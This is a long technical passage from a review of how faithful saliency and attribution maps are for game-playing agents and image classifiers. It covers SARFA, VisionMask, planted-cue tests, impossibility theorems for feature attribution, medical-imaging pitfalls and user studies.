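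The insertion metric is meant to measure how quickly the agent's original output returns, but here it gives the best scores to maps that push the output far beyond the original. Huber and colleagues noticed the related problem that some agents valued a completely covered image more highly than the real one. Atrey and colleagues object that perturbation maps rely on images the game could never display, and this objection applies equally to the insertion metric, which is meant to test those maps.

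The difference between state value and action value is easier to interpret. SARFA did best on the advantage with a suitable fill, and occlusion did best on the action value. In Ms Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps examined marked the displayed score, while the maps from every other method often did. The score is a good sign of how valuable a situation is, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

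A bright patch on the scoreboard, like the one on the Amidar agent's maps, can therefore appear even if the score doesn't affect the agent's next move, because the agent may use the score only to estimate its future reward. A researcher who relied on occlusion alone might wrongly conclude that this agent uses a shortcut, while SARFA alone might not reveal that the network uses the score at all. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether they want to explain the reward estimate or the choice of move before they choose a method. Nobody altered the score in the Ms Pac-Man experiment, so it may still have affected those agents' moves.

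### How SARFA isolates one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (*Explain Your Move*, 2019) designed SARFA to correct two faults they saw in earlier perturbation methods. Their example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in this tactic, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse. The blurring method's formula also marks a black pawn because removing it makes another bishop move more attractive, even though the chosen move remains as good as before.

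SARFA first turns the action values into probabilities with a softmax. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with one feature removed. The fall in the chosen action's probability is

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

Next, it ignores the chosen action and calculates a separate softmax over the others, $P_{\text{rem}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how much the change affects this second set of probabilities. SARFA converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1 and combines this with $\Delta p$:

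$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

The saliency $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

If the chosen move has a value of 2 and the two alternatives each have a value of 1, the chosen move's probability is 0.58. The table shows what happens when removing a piece changes these values in different ways.

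| Piece removed | Effect on the action values | Half the squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | All three fall by 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Knight | Only the chosen move falls, by 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Pawn | One alternative rises by 2 | 2.0 | 0.46 |

SARFA removes the queen from the map, as intended. It barely reduces the pawn's saliency, which would be 0.50 with $K=1$ and is still higher than the knight's. The penalty is strong only when the divergence is large, which can happen in real positions with many legal moves.

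Whether the map should leave out the pawn is also debatable. In this example, removing the pawn makes one of the alternatives the best move, so the pawn is part of the reason the agent prefers the move it chose. Puri and colleagues exclude such pieces because they want to explain the chosen move without reference to the alternatives. That is reasonable, but including the pawn would not make a map unfaithful.

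The benchmark's preprint (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) defines $K$ as the divergence itself, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The knight in the example would get a saliency of zero and the pawn would get 0.33. The journal version uses $1/(1+D_{KL})$ but swaps the two distributions, which would change the pawn's saliency only from 0.46 to 0.45. Since both versions report the same results, the mistake was probably in the preprint's description and not in the program.

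### Agreement with chess experts

Puri and colleagues compared the methods on 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers measured how well each method's scores separated the marked pieces from the rest. SARFA did better than the two earlier methods.

This test measures plausibility, because the experts explained why the move is good, not how Stockfish found it. The two explanations may overlap a good deal for a very strong program, since a piece that makes the tactic work must usually affect the result of an accurate calculation. The experts' choices are therefore some evidence of what Stockfish relied on. But the test would rank maps wrongly for a flawed agent. If an agent chose the right move because of an irrelevant piece, a faithful map would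 highlight that piece and score lower than an unfaithful map that highlighted the tactic.

Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA maps, 40.8% with maps from the blurring method and 24.6% with maps of the drop in action value. The paper's text describes the action-value maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its table. SARFA's maps clearly helped players by hinting at the solution, but a map the experts had drawn by hand might have helped even more, without containing any information about the program.

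### Training a network to draw the map

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network to produce saliency maps. Their method, VisionMask, outputs a map $m$ for every possible action, with values from 0 to 1. It uses the map to mix the original image $s$ with a fill $r$:

$$s_m=s\odot m+r\odot(1-m).$$

The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then receives this masked image. Training adjusts the maps so that the agent still chooses its original action when it sees only the salient parts, and has no preference between actions when it sees only the rest. Another term limits the area a map can highlight.

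This approach has the advantage of considering parts of the image together. For the toy Pong agent that uses the larger of two heights, VisionMask should learn to mark both the ball and the opponent, because if either were left unmarked, the agent would still have a preference based on the rest of the image. However, adding the training term for the rest of the image to the one for the chosen action hardly changed any of the scores in Super Mario Bros, so the added term's practical benefit is uncertain.

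The researchers compared VisionMask with five other methods on six tasks: Super Mario Bros, Enduro, Seaquest, Ms Pac-Man, the shooting game VizDoom and a driving simulator. The table gives the results for Super Mario Bros as percentages. Accuracy is how often the agent still chooses its original action when shown the masked image. Explainer is an earlier method that also trains a network to draw the maps.

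| Method | Accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 |
| Blurring method | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 |

VisionMask scored best on all three measures in every task, except on deletion in Super Mario Bros, where RISE did slightly better. Its lead was sometimes tiny. In the driving simulator, its accuracy was 98.1% against 97.6% for SARFA, and its insertion score was 25.8% against 25.6%.

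The accuracy results are the least surprising, because VisionMask is trained for almost exactly what accuracy measures and the other methods are not. Accuracy also depends on how a method scales its saliency values, since a value of 0.3 lets through only 30% of a pixel. The blurring method and SARFA may have highlighted some of the right places, but too faintly for the agent to recognise them. The insertion metric avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of pixels by saliency, and VisionMask also did well on that metric.

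Even a perfect accuracy score would show only that the visible parts are enough to produce the action. The second network learns what makes the agent respond, so it could find a pattern that triggers the right action even though the agent doesn't rely on that pattern in the full image. The mask's outline could contribute to such a pattern.

The fill matters here as well. When Zuo and colleagues tried four fills in Super Mario Bros, the insertion score ranged from 51.7% with black to 67.5% with the game's background. That gap of about 16 points is much larger than VisionMask's insertion lead in any of the other five tasks, which never exceeded 5 points. Black gave the worst insertion score but the best deletion score, so which fill appears to produce the most faithful maps depends on the metric.

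The researchers also removed a few highlighted objects to see what the agent would do. In one example, Mario moved left near a piranha plant, but the agent chose to jump right when they removed the plant. This is more direct evidence that the plant influenced the choice, but they show only a few examples and don't report removing low-saliency objects for comparison.

### Gradient saliency for language-model agents

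Agents built on language models leave a history of messages, instructions and tool results. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient saliency can find the step in this history that led to an action. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions, such as which policy justified cancelling a flight booking or where the booking number came from. Each question has one annotated source, proposed automatically and checked by people.

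The method doesn't need access to the agent's model. A small open model reads the history and compares the actual action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question. The method measures how sensitive this comparison is to each word, gives more weight to words related in meaning to the question, and adds up the scores for each step. The table shows how often the top-ranked step was the annotated source, over 1,041 questions about agents that used GPT-4.1. Leave-one-out deletes one step at a time, and ContextCite also repeatedly changes the history.

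| Small model | Gradient saliency with word meaning | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.8% | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.5% | 34.3% | 36.9% |

The gradient method took much less compute, needing two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out. The best method depended on which small model the researchers used, even though the agents and their actions were the same. With Qwen3.5-2B, the gradient method was worse at ranking the right step first but better at including it in the top three.

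Liu and colleagues say that they trace the visible history and don't measure what caused the action inside the agent's model. Their annotations are less subjective than the chess experts' marks, because where a booking number first appeared is usually a matter of fact. But the annotations don't show that the agent used that step. An agent could cancel a booking because the customer sounded angry, even though the annotated source was a policy that permitted the cancellation.

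### A machine with a known mechanism

All of these tests are substitutes for knowing what drives the agent. With image classifiers, researchers can get part of that knowledge by planting cues in the dataset. Huber and colleagues doubt that this would work for agents, because agents have no fixed dataset to alter and it isn't clear how a planted cue should affect a long series of decisions.

Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by testing saliency methods on agents with known flaws. The hints hidden in Atari frames were a known cue, and Pong agents that fail when their opponent stops moving have a flaw visible in their behaviour. Running the five methods on such agents and on suitable controls would show which methods reveal the flaw. Neither the benchmark nor the VisionMask study did this.

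Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console to look for a more complete answer. They took inspiration from a 2017 study in which neuroscientific methods failed to recover how a simple microprocessor works, even with perfect data. The processor was from the same family as the Atari's. Because its design was fully known, the failure had to lie in the methods. The rebuilt console is meant to allow similar tests of saliency maps, which often need gradients that an ordinary computer program doesn't provide.

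To create these gradients, the researchers rewrote the console's basic operations. Reading the memory cell at address $a$, for instance, becomes a sum over all the cells,

$$\sum_i [i=a]\,r_i=r_a,$$

where $r_i$ is the content of cell $i$, and the bracket is 1 for the right address and 0 for all others. The result is the same as before, but it now has a gradient with respect to the memory. For decisions such as whether to jump to another part of the program, the console calculates the exact result but uses a smoothed version of the decision for the gradient.

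In Space Invaders, the researchers also smoothed the cannon's position, so the joystick's gradient was no longer zero. All of the gradient for pushing right then fell on the cannon. When they traced a rightward movement of the cannon back to the joystick, they got +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and zero for up and down. Because they knew the console's wiring, they could confirm that these values identify the correct control, and they also knew where smoothing was needed. Nobody could look up where to apply smoothing in a trained network.

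The known mechanism stops at the edge of the console. Maier and colleagues state that they neither rank saliency methods nor study a learned agent, and they leave both for later work. One possible next step would be to connect an agent to the console and calculate how its action value $Q$ depends on the memory cell $b$ that holds the ball's height:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial b}=\sum_i\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial b}.$$

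Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The formula would measure the influence of the ball's position instead of separate pixels, so it would be close to a very small game-state intervention. But the console supplies only $\partial x_i/\partial b$, which describes how the game draws the ball. The other factor comes from the agent's network, and there is still no independent record of what that network has learned.

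## Image classifiers trained on known false cues

Researchers can create part of such a record for an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of several classes. They choose a cue, add it to the training pictures of one class, and measure how often adding it to a new picture changes the classifier's answer. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and relevance propagation work the same way on classifiers and agents, because both networks turn pixels into a list of scores. Few studies of agents have controlled the flaw this closely.

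### Four kinds of planted bug

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 saliency methods on classifiers with four kinds of bug: misleading backgrounds, wrong labels, partly random weights and inputs unlike the training data.

For the first bug, the researchers placed every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier could then tell empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal mask that marked the whole background and nothing else, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look and gives identical pictures a score of 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

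These two scored much higher with a second mask, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on it, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to 0.98, the highest score. This mask is a much easier test because it is built partly from the output of the method being tested. Both sets of scores also come only from the flawed classifier, so a method that marks the sky for every classifier would score well.

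The maps did not reveal the wrong labels. After flipping 10% of the training labels, the researchers compared maps of the same picture from a classifier that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The maps may still be faithful, since the classifiers could both use the same feature, such as a dog's face, but assign it different labels.

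Randomizing the weights of the upper layers barely changed the maps from several methods, including guided backpropagation and one form of relevance propagation. These methods mostly keep positive contributions as they work back through the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues' rule for the pinball agent does the same, so its maps need this check too.

In the last test, classifiers were shown pictures of clothes, and some had been trained on other kinds of image. VarGrad maps from a classifier trained on ordinary photographs looked very similar to those from one trained on clothes, with an SSIM of 0.87. But the correlation between their rankings of the pixels by importance was only 0.03.

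### Measuring detection and false alarms

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms, which the 2020 background test did not. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

They first tested how strongly each classifier relied on the cue. If $f(x)$ is the class that the classifier gives to picture $x$, $x+c$ is the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the cue, the spurious score is

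$$P\big(f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\ne j\big).$$

A score of 0.9 means adding the cue makes the classifier switch to class $j$ for 90% of the pictures it had put in other classes. The researchers called a classifier flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. This test establishes the flaw from behaviour alone, unlike the experiment with hint pixels in Atari games.

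They then compared saliency maps of tagged pictures with a mask that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity for each type of classifier. A useful method should score high for flawed classifiers and low for normal ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
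| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can detect a visible cue that the user already suspects, but also give false alarms. The results for dogs cast doubt on the first conclusion. Gradient maps matched the tag better for classifiers that ignored it than for those that relied on it, and the other methods separated the two groups only slightly. Integrated gradients did better on hand X-rays, but a user would still need to compare against a normal classifier to know whether a score of 0.67 was high.

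The blurred background was much harder to detect. No method scored above 0.35 for it in any of the three tasks, and the scores for hand X-rays ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. However, the mask may be a poor reference for this cue, because a classifier could recognise the blur from the contrast between a sharp hand and a soft background, and a faithful map would then highlight the hand's outline. The perturbation saliency that Greydanus and colleagues used on Atari agents would probably miss this cue too, because blurring an already blurred area changes very little.

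### Confirming a suspected cue and finding an unsuspected one

To test whether a classifier relies on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing a tagged picture and generating a map for the class that goes with the tag. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged pictures, where even a faithful map has no tag to highlight.

To imitate this second situation, the researchers compared maps of untagged pictures from flawed and normal classifiers. High similarity would mean that the flawed classifier's maps contained nothing to alert the user. For hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.75, but the other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' scale counts as weak. To tell whether the flaw caused these differences, we would also need to know how much maps vary between normal classifiers that started from different random weights. The researchers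 trained five classifiers of each type but don't report this comparison.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept, such as a tag, for which the user supplies example pictures.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Normal, warned | Flawed, warned |
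|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. This is true if "effective" means that people rejected the flawed classifier, but SmoothGrad maps did lower its median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had no warning, which the researchers mark as statistically significant. Of the participants, 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning. In the 2020 study, which had 54 participants, the median rating with SmoothGrad maps was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, although some people still recommended the flawed one.

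Saliency maps may also contain evidence that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a second classifier to judge from a single map whether the network behind it relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they made 100 flawed and 100 clean networks that recognised simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the other 30. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On maps made with integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time for another. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with maps of pictures that had no cue and belonged to unrelated classes.

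Cardozo and colleagues describe these cues as unknown, but the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same cue, so it was not discovering a cue nobody had thought of. It may also have recognised some other effect of training on altered pictures, so networks trained with the cue attached to classes at random would have been better controls.

Their criticism of SSIM is more convincing. They made heatmaps of noise and compared them with a mask of the cue, as in the 2022 study. The noise scored 0.965, and a perfect map scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the SSIM score probably depends on how researchers scale the maps and how much of the picture is empty. The second classifier scored 51% on the noise maps, which shows that they contain no useful information.

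### When attributions cannot settle the question

A saliency map can have attractive mathematical properties and still be a poor guide to what a model will do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are both complete and linear. Let $\phi_j(f,x)$ be the credit that a method gives to feature $j$ when it explains the model $f$ at the input $x$. The method is complete if

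$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the credit for a feature depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

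The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output stays the same or that it rises. The proof assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside this range, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes every model that matches one of the hypotheses within the range and follows a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this second condition.

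Any rule that chooses between the two hypotheses from the attributions alone then satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each for the model where that probability is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

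A small example shows why. Let $x$ be the brightness of a watermark, with a present value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Three models have the following outputs:

| Output | Credit for the watermark | Effect of making it slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | rises |
| $\min(2x,1)$ | 1 | stays the same |
| $\min(4x,\,3-2x)$ | 1 | falls |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value, so a complete method must give the watermark a credit of 1 in each case. That credit correctly gives the effect of removing the watermark, but it doesn't show what smaller changes would do. When a model uses several features, a feature's credit may not even match the effect of removing it. In the CoinRun example where a coin counts only beside a wall, integrated gradients gave the coin and the wall a credit of 1 each, but removing either one would lower the value estimate by 2.

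The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case. Their models include $ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x=1$, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. This depends on the baseline more than their statement implies. The signs differ for about 31% of models if the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only about 2% if it is always 0.8, which also meets their printed condition.

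In experiments on three image datasets, all the methods tested did about as well as guessing, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the task was to predict whether changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range would have an unusually large effect on the output. A map could fail at this and still correctly mark a tag or a ball that covers many pixels.

The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that cover or blur parts of an image, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA and RISE. Relevance propagation conserves the total score, but this alone doesn't make it complete and linear in the sense the theorem requires. Plain gradients are guaranteed to detect sensitivity to a sufficiently small change, though they may be wrong about larger ones.

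Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ runs, their test never mistakes an irrelevant feature for a relevant one, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

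For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, reaching an estimated 20,000 for a ten-pixel watermark.

Two other impossibility results concern features that carry nearly the same information, as the ball and the opponent do in Pong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for correlated features can't describe even some very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead, which is similar to erasing the ball and the opponent together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is the same for all of them must be wrong for some of them. This matters less to someone inspecting one agent who doesn't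 need a ranking that fits others.

### Newer tests with planted cues

Most of these experiments made the model rely very strongly on the cue, and a map may miss a weaker dependence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) addresses this by training a series of classifiers, adding a coloured block to a larger share of the training pictures each time, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. It measures how much worse each classifier does when the block is missing, and checks whether the attributions change along with that drop in performance. A similar series of Atari agents could answer the same question for the hidden hints.

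*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for a method that divides credit between a picture and its accompanying text rather than between pixels. At one threshold, the method flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised detection of text cues to 81.0% but also produced false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. The method compares each case with a reference population, so its results depend on whether that population is suitable.

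Planted cues can also test the scores that researchers use to rank saliency methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) evaluates saliency methods with a new faithfulness score, then tests the same methods on a classifier that has learned a false background cue. The same method did best on both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the background test used SSIM (structural similarity index). Still, Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark has no such check.

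A planted cue is sometimes easier to find without a saliency map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a small white square in the corner of every car picture. It was right on 98.0% of test pictures with the square and 63.0% of clean ones. This difference clearly exposes the shortcut, although the book says that accuracy alone can't and that saliency maps can, "but only if you know to check". Comparing accuracy with and without the square also requires someone to suspect the shortcut first.

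Some cues would be hard to spot even on a good map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position from image to image. Both papers propose combining many maps, as Beylier and colleagues did with objects in Atari games, instead of inspecting them one at a time.

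### Pitfalls in medical imaging

When a heatmap highlights a tumour, doctors need to know whether the network used the tumour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) tested saliency maps of a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through attention. The researchers used four versions of the deletion metric, which removes the most salient patches first.

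Three versions replaced the patches with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevented the network from using the patches at all. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all the layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
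|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as the best maps and slightly better than HiResCAM. Black and white were both outside the test scans' brightness range, so the replacement patches probably disrupted the network wherever they fell. Attention masking separated the maps from the random order much more clearly.

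Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the type of replacement, but the table supports a weaker claim. The same two methods came first in all four versions, and the differences between them were small compared with their uncertainty. The type of replacement had a much larger effect on whether the maps appeared to work at all than on the ranking.

They also tested maps that averaged the evidence for all three diagnoses. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the area for the random order. Huber and colleagues found a similar problem with the blurring method, which combines all of an agent's actions.

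The MRI network was right only 57% of the time, and the study covers one network and one task. Faithfulness can still be tested at low accuracy, since something determines an inaccurate network's answers too. But the scans contained no planted cue, so the test can't show whether any of the maps would reveal that a network relied on the wrong evidence.

Better controls could narrow that gap. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) audits saliency maps for mammograms by comparing them with maps from networks with random weights and from a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a network. It also fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measures how much the network's score drops, then does the same with up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. It counts only the difference between these drops as reliance on the lesion. *Explaining AI-Image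 Detection* (2026) similarly accepts a map only if it beats maps made without the network. For one detector of fake photographs, none of the maps beat a random one, while for another, 12 of 17 did.

### From pictures to games

The results about false alarms and replacement patches apply directly to agents, because they concern how a saliency method responds to a network and an image. The impossibility theorem also applies to integrated gradients, which Hilton and colleagues used in CoinRun, if the agent's network is flexible enough, regardless of how it was trained.

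The spurious score is easy to adapt too, for example by counting how often a false hint changes an Atari agent's move. But a changed move can affect the rest of the game, whereas a classifier's changed answer for one picture doesn't affect its answers for others. If a false cue changes 1% of an agent's moves, a game of 1,000 moves will contain about ten changed moves, and any of them could lose a life or lead to a part of the game the agent has never seen.

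The agent's moves also determine which images it receives next. A flawed agent and a control agent will soon be looking at different screens, so a difference between their saliency maps may come from the screens rather than from what the agents have learned. Giving both agents the same recorded frames solves this problem, but the agents have to play to show how each deals with its own mistakes. Agents with memory also need the same earlier frames, since a cue may affect a move after the cue has left the screen.

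Games are easier to edit realistically than medical images. Researchers cannot scan the same patient again without the tumour, so they have to paint over it, and the result may not look natural. In a game, they can move a ball by changing one or two numbers in memory, and the game redraws the affected pixels. This makes the repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much more practical.

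This could also help find unsuspected cues. A program could alter each object in the game's state in turn and record which changes affect the agent's moves, so no one would have to guess which object matters. It would still need to change some objects together, such as the ball and the opponent in Pong. It would also miss cues that the game's state doesn't list, such as the picture's overall brightness or sharpness. Researchers would have to test for those by changing how the game draws its images.

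## Whether people recognise flawed agents from saliency maps

Altering a game can show what an agent relies on, but a saliency map helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. Even a faithful map can fail to reveal a flaw. Maps of the Pong agents highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did matter to the agents, but still looked like the maps of a good player. A flaw may also appear as a missing highlight, which is easier to overlook than a bright patch in an odd place, or affect only moments that the user never sees.

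People can also find a flaw using a wrong map. If a method highlighted every small bright object, its maps would lead people to reject an agent that copies hidden hints, but also a sound one. A study that included both agents would reveal this problem. It would still measure whether the maps are useful, not whether they are faithful, because the two agents' maps could differ in a way unrelated to the flaw, like the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

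### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether saliency maps help non-experts understand an agent. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants of the map at each decision. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

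The agent uses a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. The value of an action is the sum of their predictions:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

A chart of "reward bars" shows each prediction $Q_c$ separately, so a user can see, for example, that the agent chooses one attack because it predicts less harm to its allies.

The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as by turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%, and measuring how much each prediction changed. Many of these changes produce situations that could occur in the game, which is an advantage over blurring. But a single decision has 120 possible maps, five for each of the 24 bars (six bars for each of the four actions).

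Of four groups, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic concepts.

People who saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all participants, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). The published test statistics imply that seeing the bars accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores, and seeing the maps for about 2.4%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both, but they don't report a direct comparison between people who saw both and people who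 saw only the bars.

Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's next attack. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that saliency maps of whole objects didn't help people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves any more than plain screenshots did.

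The strategy agent also had a real flaw, which the researchers call "paranoia". It expected large penalties for hurting its allies even when it attacked enemies. It had learned these estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked allies at random, but it almost never did so after training, so the estimates no longer made sense. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the reward bars. This is unsurprising because the bars display the exaggerated penalties directly, while a faithful saliency map could show which objects influence a penalty but not that the penalty is too large. More people might have found the flaw if the researchers had asked them to look for one.

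Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. But if about half of all participants saw the maps, 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

The scaling of the maps may have misled some people. The researchers divided each map's values by the largest value that type of map had reached in recorded games. If changing an object's health altered a prediction by at most 10 points, and changing its side altered it by at most 100, the strongest effect of each would look equally bright. One participant, who had seen both explanations, reasoned that the agent "considers own HP first then Friend/Enemy status" (HP is health) and predicted the wrong attack. It isn't clear that the maps caused this mistake, but people can't safely rank properties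 by brightness after this scaling, even if each map is faithful on its own.

### Pac-Man agents with different goals

Huber, who led the Atari benchmark, had also studied how people use saliency maps. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three DQN agents to play Ms Pac-Man. One learned from the normal game score. Another earned reward only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible. The third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. An agent like the third could have helped to test the 2018 explanation of why Ms Pac-Man agents ignored ghosts, but all three agents' maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man.

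The researchers recruited 133 people online and showed them five short clips of each agent. Some participants saw random moments from the agent's play. Others saw moments when its choice seemed to matter most, as measured by the gap between its highest and second-highest action values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a).$$

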